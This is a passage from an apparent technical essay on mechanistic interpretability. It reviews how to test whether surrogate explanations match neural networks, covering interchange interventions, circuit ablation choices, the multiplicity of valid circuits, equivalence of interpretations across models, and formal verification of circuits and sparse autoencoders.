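Roughly, the theorem holds because the map itself can compute what the algorithm computes. Each input produces different activations, so a map can identify the input from them and assign the values the algorithm's variables would have. After an interchange, the map must turn the mixed values back into activations. By the third assumption, it can choose activations from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The same freedom makes trivial encodings fully abstract.

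The experiments suggest that such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tried to align it with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but a flexible non-linear map aligned the algorithm with every model, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

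For the largest model, they also measured the match during training. The model began to do the task around step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

One response is to allow only linear maps. *Causal Abstraction* covers more general maps, but most practical work has kept to linear ones. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) learns a low-rank orthogonal matrix, which picks out a flat subspace of the activations. A linear map is also enough for Network C. But some networks may store a variable in a curved or otherwise non-linear way, and a search limited to linear maps would then reject a correct surrogate. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade off the accuracy of a map against its complexity, and recommend deciding case by case.

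Testing the map on new inputs also helps, but the test has to be demanding. The learned map passed on new sentences with names from the training sentences, but failed when the names were new too. An ordinary train-test split would have missed this failure.

I think anyone who claims that a surrogate matches a network's internals should fix the family of maps before the search and report what the same search finds in a network with random weights. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

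### Activations that never occur in use

Interchange interventions use activations from real inputs but can combine them in ways that no single input does. Suppose a network copies its input x to two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs h₁ + 50·|h₁ − h₂|. Without intervention, the neurons are equal and the output is x. If we copy h₁ = 4 into a run where x = 1, h₂ is still 1, so the output is 4 + 50·3 = 154. A surrogate that stores x in one variable, aligned with h₁ alone, predicts 4 for the same intervention.

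Like the process that receives a private channel and never listens on it, this intervention breaks a rule that the rest of the system relies on. The failure does show that the network stores x in two places, and aligning the variable with both neurons repairs the prediction. But an engineer who only calls the network would see no difference between it and the first surrogate.

Tests of circuits have a similar problem, because they ablate, or replace, the activations outside the circuit, and the result can depend on the replacement values. Suppose a neuron u is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, and a later part of the network adds 1 − |2u − 1| to the output. This term is 0 in both cases, so a circuit without u seems complete. The circuit passes the test if a researcher replaces u with its value on another input, because the output doesn't change, but fails if the researcher uses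 u's average, 0.5, which raises the output by 1.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that such choices matter for real circuits. They measured the faithfulness of circuits from earlier research under different kinds of ablation, and the scores were highly sensitive to apparently minor changes. They concluded that a score depends partly on the researchers' choices, not just on the circuit. The 2026 papers described earlier still differ on whether to use corrupted or average activations.

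One remedy is to state the choice as part of the claim. The 2025 definition of approximate abstraction by Geiger and colleagues requires a measure of how well two states match, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Two scores are comparable only if all three are the same.

Another remedy is to choose replacements that shouldn't change the output if the surrogate is correct. Causal scrubbing, which Jenner considers closely related to his own framework, replaces activations with those from inputs on which the surrogate's variable has the same value. In the addition example, we could replace the activations for P on (1, 2, 3) with those from (2, 1, 9), because P is 3 for both. The output should stay at 6. This keeps the test closer to normal use, but it favours uninformative surrogates. If a surrogate treats every detail of the input as important,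 the method permits no replacements and the surrogate passes automatically.

Whether a surrogate's failure on unusual activations should count against it depends on who could cause those activations. Some engineers steer language models by adding a vector to the activations during use. They have to deal with states that no input produces, so they need a surrogate that predicts what the network does in those states. For everyone else, such failures are better treated as clues about the mechanism than as counterexamples.

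### Two inputs that always agree

A surrogate that passes every permitted intervention may still describe the mechanism wrongly. Jørgensen gives an example in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*. In a simple version, a network reads two values, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, which are equal in every input it receives. The network copies x₁ to a neuron h, outputs h, and ignores x₂. The surrogate instead copies x₂ to h and outputs h.

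On every permitted input, x₁ = x₂, so both systems return the same value when we don't intervene. If we set h to 0 or 1, both return that value. The commuting condition therefore holds for every permitted input and every intervention on h, and the surrogate counts as an abstraction. But it has the wrong cause for the output, because the network returns x₁ and the surrogate returns x₂. Its prediction is therefore wrong on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

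A commenter on the post replied that the explanation should state the condition x₁ = x₂. Jørgensen agrees that this would make the surrogate's predictions reliable, but not that it would make the surrogate a good mechanistic explanation. The condition is a contract in the sense used earlier, so the surrogate is safe for someone who only calls the network under that contract, but not for someone who wants to know which input the network uses.

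Another commenter observed that this kind of failure is always possible. For any surrogate that is valid on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a network that matches the original on that set but behaves differently on one other input. Jørgensen agrees and replies that researchers need assumptions that exclude such networks, and should state them. Testing more interventions on h would not help, because the error occurs in the step before h. Setting x₁ and x₂ separately would expose the error, but it requires inputs outside the range for which the claim was made.

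### What each kind of test can separate

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts, examines how much looking inside a network helps in practice, using networks small enough to check every candidate. The main network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The experimenters enumerated every possible subcircuit, each of which keeps some of the neurons and some of the connections between them.

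Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. The experimenters numbered each subcircuit according to the neurons it keeps, and 34 and 44 were among the best. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor using inputs far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1, clearly separated these two. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the two tests favoured different subcircuits. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 with noise but worse on distant inputs.

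When the experimenters intervened by setting neurons shared by the subcircuit and the full network to normal values, number 34 followed the network slightly more closely than number 44. Extreme values didn't help distinguish the subcircuits, because the neurons' activation function levels off and most subcircuits then passed. Setting neurons outside the subcircuit to normal values made little difference to either candidate, but setting them to extreme values made every subcircuit fail.

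*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, uses counterfactual tests, which combine activations from a clean run and a corrupted run. Two of the tests change activations inside the subcircuit. They measure whether its clean activations restore the right answer in a corrupted run, and whether its corrupted activations spoil the answer in a clean run. Several subcircuits had perfect scores on both. The other two tests change activations outside the subcircuit and measure whether the rest of the network can restore or spoil the answer. Subcircuit 34 alone scored highest on these.

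But number 34 specifies only which neurons to keep. Different choices of connections between those neurons all received the same scores, even when neither choice contained the other. So each larger class of tests separated more candidates, but the largest still left a tie. This evidence comes from tiny networks with four ideal inputs, so it doesn't show how the tests compare on a language model. It suggests that people who test a circuit should change the rest of the network as well as the circuit, since the candidates differed most when the rest was changed.

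### When agreement on outputs is enough

An engineer who only calls the network doesn't need a surrogate with matching internals, as long as a proof or an enforceable contract covers every input the surrounding software can supply. Jenner imagines a simple Python program that is guaranteed to behave much like the network but uses an entirely different algorithm, and he thinks it would still be extremely useful.

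The guarantee is hard to get. Jenner hypothesizes that the most practical way to approximate a complicated computation reliably across many inputs is to approximate its internal structure. He offers little support for this beyond intuition and some examples, but it does hold for the clipping network f. Anyone who reads f's second neuron, ReLU(x − 10), can tell that f's behaviour changes at 10, without testing any input above 10. The internals are useful here as evidence about outputs, so a complete test of the outputs would make that evidence unnecessary.

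The surrogate must match the network's internals when someone intends to change them. The rescaled clipping network f′ has the same outputs as f, but pruning small weights ruins only f′. A surrogate based only on outputs is the same for both networks, so it can't predict which one pruning will ruin. Nor can such a surrogate predict what will happen when an engineer steers a language model or removes one of its components. For that, the surrogate needs variables that correspond to the parts the engineer will change, and it should be tested with changes of the same kind and size.

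A surrogate must also match the network's internals if it is used to support claims about the network's mechanism. Suppose a regulator asks whether a loan network uses applicants' postcodes, and in the bank's records each postcode always goes with the same branch. A surrogate that uses the branch and one that uses the postcode can both agree with the network on every applicant. To answer the regulator, the bank has to test the network on artificial applications in which postcode and branch don't correspond, or trace how the network computes its decision from each input.

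## Comparing explanations across networks and across circuits

Full abstraction compares surrogates with each other, so it needs a rule for when two of them are equivalent. Two automata are usually considered equivalent if they accept the same strings. Choosing a rule for circuits is harder. A useful rule has to be stricter than comparing only outputs, which ignores the mechanism, usually the reason for extracting a circuit. But it also has to be looser than comparing every edge, because then a single unimportant edge would make two circuits different.

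### How many explanations one small network allows

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard criteria for a mechanistic explanation allow only one explanation per network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search began with circuits. The researchers ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on every validation input. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if only 2 does, it is an AND gate. A reading is valid only if each later neuron also works as a gate applied to the earlier ones. The 85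 circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for alignment maps under which the network passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such maps after discarding redundant ones, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible, because they use different gates or put the same gate in different places.

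As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. These are undercounts, because the first search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one valid explanation. Training one network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

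Suppose an extraction method returns one of the 45,543 readings at random. It will probably return surrogates with different gates for two identical copies of the XOR network, so preservation fails if equivalent surrogates must have the same gates. If they only need the same outputs, preservation holds, because every reading computes XOR. But this equivalence leaves out everything the explanation adds to "this network computes XOR".

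Pre-trained language models have the same problem to some extent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes of this ambiguity. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit the data. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient on their own. The remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, which in terms of full abstraction shrinks the set of surrogates. The remedy for overdetermination is to use more targeted interventions, which enlarges the class of contexts.

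### Equivalence through implementations

Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a network may have many explanations and ask when two explanations are equivalent. Their work seems to be the published interpretability research closest to full abstraction.

The comparison assumes a fixed task, meaning a set of inputs, and a fixed network architecture. An interpretation is an algorithm whose variables stand for parts of the network under an alignment map. An implementation of an interpretation is any setting of the architecture's weights that gives a network the interpretation describes faithfully on the task, under some permitted alignment map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

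Sun and Toneva allow for approximate equivalence by measuring the distance between two implementations, which they do by comparing the implementations' internal values on the task's inputs. The distance between two interpretations is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other set. If implementations were points on a line, with one set at 0 and 1 and the other at 0, 1 and 5, the distance would be 4, because the point at 5 is 4 away from the nearest point in the first set.

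Interpretive compression is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, so it is 1 for the first set and 5 for the second. It measures how much detail an interpretation leaves out. If the interpretation is the whole circuit and only one alignment map is allowed, there is one implementation and the compression is zero. If the interpretation is just "returns the right answer" and every alignment map is allowed, every circuit that solves the task is an implementation, and the compression is as large as possible.

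Comparing explanations requires a fixed level of description. Suppose one network checks a list by sorting it and another by counting, and both always give the same answer. At a coarse enough level, "returns the right answer" describes both. At a fine enough level, a third network could implement both methods by running them in parallel and averaging their answers. Sun and Toneva prove that if we can choose the level freely, equivalence of interpretations reduces to equality of outputs.

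### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their algorithm, Congruity, compares two networks without first interpreting either:

1. For each network, find components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change or disable some of these components to make variants, which should share the original's interpretation.
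3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's, in both directions, and use the larger error as the distance.
4. Score 1 if a sample from the first network is at least as close to another sample from the same network as to one from the second network, and 0 otherwise. Do the same starting from the second network, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat this n times, let s be the total, and return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

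If the two sets of variants are the same, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and the result are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and the result is 0.

The formula can also return 1 when the sets are different. This happens if the first network always scores 1 and the second always scores 0, which could occur if the first network's variants were nearly identical and the second's were scattered widely around them. Reporting the two scores separately would be safer.

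The choice of changes in step 2 determines the level of description. The choice also needs care, because disabling several components that don't matter individually could give a "variant" that no longer does the task.

### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that relate the distance between interpretations, D, to the distance between activations, r. They assume that:

- the two networks' outputs differ by at most Δ on the task;
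- in each network, a linear map can turn any layer's activations into the output, and another can turn the output into the activations, with errors of at most δ₁ for the first network and δ₂ for the second;
- a small change to a circuit changes its activations by at most L times as much;
- the distance between implementations depends only on features that the activations reveal to within ω.

The upper bound also requires that at least one implementation of the second interpretation have well-behaved activations when described in the first network's terms. Write κ₁ and κ₂ for the two compressions and e for δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The bounds are

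D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + r + e and D ≥ (r − e)/(L + 1).

The upper bound implies that interpretations are close if the activations are similar and neither interpretation leaves out much detail. For a very coarse interpretation, κ is large and the bound gives little information.

The lower bound is meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations. But a lemma in the paper's appendix proves that r is at most e under the same assumptions. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and because distances can't be negative, the bound never rules out equivalence. Evidence that Congruity can distinguish interpretations has to come from experiments.

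### Sorting, counting and two families of language models

The first experiment used a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four start by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which works because repeated numbers end up side by side after sorting. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers and checking whether any two counts are equal.

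They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants, with two to six layers, to follow the same steps. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Congruity therefore separated networks with nearly the same outputs and reflected how similar their methods were.

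The second experiment used GPT-2 and Pythia language models on naming the recipient in a sentence about two people. Earlier research had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that for this task it may be enough to interpret Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B, which has about seventeen times as many parameters.

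This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's because the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could affect the activations even if the algorithm were the same. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

In the third experiment, they compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token and identifying a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and no different for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and the punctuation that ends a sentence. They had expected this because predicting these tokens seems to depend mostly on grammar. But 0.48 is well above the 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia, so it is hard to say what a score means outside its own experiment.

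### How this differs from full abstraction

The definition is similar in form to observational equivalence, with implementations in place of contexts. It also provides an equivalence on explanations that ignores how they are written, which full abstraction needs.

But it covers only one task and leaves out the surrounding system. If the task is inputs from 0 to 10, "return x" is a faithful interpretation of both the clipping network f and the network g(x) = ReLU(x), even though they give different outputs for an input of 12. To use the result in a deployed system, an engineer would also need a contract that limits the system to inputs from the task.

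The permutation networks show a mismatch in the other direction. If a sorting network and a counting network give the same answers, no context that only calls them can distinguish them, yet their interpretations differ. Preservation therefore fails for these contexts, as Sun and Toneva want. Stating their aim as full abstraction would require a finer equivalence on networks, based on contexts that can also intervene on internal values.

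### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Circuit extraction can also violate preservation by accident. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence like A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

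The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was similarly small in the other models but statistically reliable in all five. Circuits for rare words were also larger in every model except the smallest. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

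Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised edges should help mainly on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, circuits with different edges also worked across bands.

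They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between swaps within a band and across bands. I put less weight on this result because the swaps that worked best were close to the last layer, where the activations may already contain the answer. If so, the result shows that each model stores the answer in the same way across bands, but not that it finds it in the same way.

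Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation, which Makou and colleagues say is more common, keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation, and the gap was largest in the largest model. A source-level score can therefore include the effects of edges outside the circuit.

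To check that their tests could detect specialisation where it existed, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. They disabled components in six models and confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

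### Which equivalence would restore preservation?

Suppose we treat each model and frequency band pair as a separate source term. If the model copies in the same way for every band, the terms for that model are equivalent. But their circuits have different edges, so preservation fails when we compare circuits by shape. It fails even within one band, because repeated extractions give different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for a band.

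One remedy is to make the map more stable by extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that most of them share. In the largest model, this raised the overlap between edge sets from 0.366 to 0.656. The edge sets are still far from identical, so the equivalence also has to become coarser.

Two circuits can be called equivalent if they are about equally accurate on every band. By this definition, circuits from different bands are equivalent in most of the models, but not in the largest. In that model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Even so, an engineer who needs a surrogate for prompts with rare words can't treat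 the two kinds of circuit as interchangeable.

Two equally accurate circuits can also succeed on different prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and an equivalence that required the same result on each prompt would still treat many of them as different.

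Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found even less agreement when varying the extraction method. Mahale combined published choices of search method, ablation, metric and other settings to extract 7,561 circuits from GPT-2 small for the task of naming the recipient. The median pair shared 4% of its edges. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they got right was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable, so "many circuits, one mechanism" doesn't explain the variation.

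However, many of these circuits would have failed any reasonable test of faithfulness. A third of them had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. The most accurate circuits agreed on up to 92% of prompts, but two circuits that are each 95% accurate would agree on about 90% by chance. Their low kappa mainly shows that their few errors fall on different prompts, and the same seems to be true of the copying circuits.

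Mahale also compared circuits much more coarsely. Because the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, Mahale wrote a program that summarises each circuit in a short statement of its size and which layers matter most. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers, and 73% of pairs received different statements. This fell to 27% when Mahale compared only the layers, for circuits of the same size. So coarser descriptions can still differ if they include a detail that varies from one extraction to the next.

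For the copying task, I think the best available equivalence between circuits built from several extractions is equal accuracy on each band, within a stated tolerance. Researchers should fix this equivalence before they see the circuits, and test reflection by checking that it still separates mechanisms known to be different. The two-cue task is an easy test because the two rules give different answers, so accuracy alone can separate them. The permutation networks of Sun and Toneva are a harder test because equal accuracy would put nearly all 600 in one class, including those that sort and those that count. A claim about mechanism therefore needs an equivalence that also compares how circuits respond to interventions.

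## Proving agreement over a stated set of inputs

If a surrogate and a network agree on every input that a contract allows, they are interchangeable in every context that keeps to the contract and only calls them. Testing can't establish this agreement over a continuous range, such as every reading from 0 to 10, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. A proof can cover the whole range because a ReLU network applies one of finitely many linear formulas to each input, depending on which neurons are active. A verifier is software that looks for such proofs.

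### A certificate for f and s

The difference between the surrogate s(x) = x and the clipping network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10) is itself a small network:

d(x) = s(x) − f(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 10).

If x is between 0 and 10, then ReLU(x) = x, because x isn't negative, and ReLU(x − 10) = 0, because x − 10 isn't positive. So d(x) = x − x + 0 = 0, and f and s agree exactly on the whole range. If x is between 0 and 12, the first neuron still returns x, which leaves d(x) = ReLU(x − 10). Since x − 10 is at most 2, d(x) is between 0 and 2, and reaches 2 at x = 12.

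The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, replaces each quantity by its range. For inputs from 0 to 12, x and ReLU(x) both range from 0 to 12, and ReLU(x − 10) ranges from 0 to 2. The method treats these quantities as unrelated, so it bounds d between −12 and 14. This bound is correct but useless, because the method doesn't use the fact that x and ReLU(x) are equal on these inputs.

Better verifiers keep track of how each quantity depends on the input, so that x − x cancels. When a neuron may be on or off, they enclose its output between two straight lines. Here, ReLU(x − 10) lies between 0 and x/6, which again gives a maximum of 2. If the lines are too loose, the verifier can split the inputs where the neuron switches and bound each part separately. But n neurons that might switch can produce 2ⁿ parts, so most verifiers for large networks use bounds that are always correct but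 sometimes too loose to prove a true claim.

### Certifying a circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this method to circuits. Write f_G(z) for the full network's output on input z, and f_C(z | α) for the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has the values α. For a fixed α, the circuit is input-robust over a region Z with tolerance δ if

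‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

In the experiments, Z consists of small cubes around a few chosen images. Each cube contains every input whose values are all within ε of the image's.

Patching-robustness fixes the input and varies the replacement values. It requires, for each chosen image x, that

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the network produces on some input in Z.

This removes the need to choose between zeros, averages and other replacement values, a choice that can change a circuit's score. But the condition is weak when Z is small. If Z contains only x, the replacement values are those the network computes on x, so even an empty circuit passes.

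A standard verifier accepts only one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into a doubled network. To verify input-robustness, they give both halves the same input, as Xiang and Shao did when they joined a network to its compressed version. To verify patching-robustness, they give the circuit x and the full network any z in Z, and add connections that supply the full network's activations in place of the components the circuit leaves out.

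### Removing components one at a time

Hadad and colleagues find a circuit with a greedy search that starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layers. At each component, the verifier tries to prove that the circuit would still satisfy the condition without that component, and the search deletes the component if the proof succeeds. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the search has to keep the component to preserve the guarantee.

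The result may be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network returns x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also returns x₂ on all four inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
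| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their quasi-minimal example. But removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

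On this network, the greedy search can delete only v₆. Deleting any other component either removes v₁ or leaves the deleted component's partner uncancelled, so the search returns five components when one would be enough.

A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotonic test, the greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR test isn't monotonic, because v₁ alone is faithful but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful.

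Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is strict and fails for any network that copies its input to two neurons, because no input gives those neurons different values. The guarantee of subset-minimality depends on this condition, but the robustness certificates don't.

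For monotonic tests, there is also a way to find the smallest circuit. A set of components is blocking if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Listing only the small blocking sets gives a lower bound on its size. In experiments on handwritten digits, some greedy circuits matched the bound given by blocking sets of up to three neurons.

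### What certified circuits cost

The main experiments compare two versions of the greedy search, one that checks only three sampled images and one that certifies the cubes around them. Hadad and colleagues then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the first version were also robust on those cubes. The sizes and times below are averages. Each size is a number of neurons or of convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors.

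| Task | Whole network | ε | δ | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified circuit | Time for certified search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
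| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average. Certified circuits took much longer to find but had only about one to three more components each. The robustness percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

For the three classification tasks, the certificate covers only the logit of the correct class. A difference of 2 in that logit can change the odds between the correct class and another by a factor of about 7. The other logits can differ by any amount, so the circuit and the network may give different labels. When Hadad and colleagues instead required all ten digit logits to stay within 4, the certified circuits kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons, so they were hardly simpler than the network.

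Larger regions have a similar effect. With ε = 0.05 on the digits, certified circuits had 28.8 neurons and took 28 minutes to find, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. Even this region would make an odd contract, because every image would have to be almost identical to one of three chosen images. An engineer can't buy a camera that ensures this, as they could buy a sensor that reads only from 0 to 10.

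The patching experiments gave smaller circuits in some cases. On the digits, circuits certified for a range of replacement values had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found by replacing activations with zeros and 19.2 for circuits found by replacing them with averages. Only 58% of the zero-replacement circuits and 56% of the average-replacement circuits were patching-robust. On CIFAR-10, however, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters. The verifier timed out on 31% of the cases in that comparison, and the reported percentages exclude those cases.

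### Single layers of language models

Explanations of language models often rely on replacement networks with many features, few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from such features, and a transcoder uses them to reproduce the output of an MLP layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how far these replacements can be from the originals. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to its layer on a region of inputs if no coordinate of its output differs from the original by more than δ anywhere in that region.

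The region is a box around the activations that result from replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. A verifier then bounds the difference between the layer and its replacement over this region, as in the certificate for f and s. The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified error was below 1, which is about as much as the synonyms can change the model's own activations. Later layers had larger certified errors. The box also contains activations that no sentence produces, so a large bound doesn't prove that any real paraphrase causes a large error.

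Including the verifier's bound in the layer-6 autoencoder's training objective reduced the certified error by about 90%. But only two or three of the autoencoder's twenty strongest features were guaranteed to remain in the top twenty throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to instability in GPT-2 itself. The model changes its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word, so an accurate replacement for it will have unstable features too.

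The models range from 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and seem to be the largest for which anyone has certified a surrogate's error as of 2026. But each certificate covers only one layer. The certificates can be combined only if every output one block can produce lies inside the region certified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region is about five times too small, so there is still no certificate for the whole model.

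### How an explanation can shorten a proof

If the set of inputs is finite, one can prove a claim about all of them by running the network on each. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that understanding a network can make such a proof much shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

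The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4. Most of the shorter proofs use this explanation to group inputs and assume the worst case for anything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound.

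| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group cases using the attention pattern | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around the head | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof works because the head's output is a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input (5, 17, 40, 23) if it is right on every sequence that ends in 23, has 40 as its maximum, and has either 5 or 17 as its only other number. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

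These proofs are about the network's accuracy, which here equals its rate of agreement with the surrogate "return the largest number", because that surrogate is always right. The second proof therefore shows that the network and the surrogate agree on at least 95.31% of inputs, on average across the 151 models. It guarantees nothing for a context that submits only the remaining inputs.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) directly compare each network with a surrogate, an idealised network they build from an explanation of the original's weights. Each original network combines two rearrangements of five objects, so it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. They calculate how far the surrogate's correct logit is ahead of every other logit. If that lead is larger than the combined error in the two logits, the original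 network must give the same answer. The surrogate is so symmetrical that checking one input is enough to cover all 14,400.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave a lower bound of 0 for roughly half. Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks where the proof failed and found that many didn't fit the explanation, which makes those failures informative.

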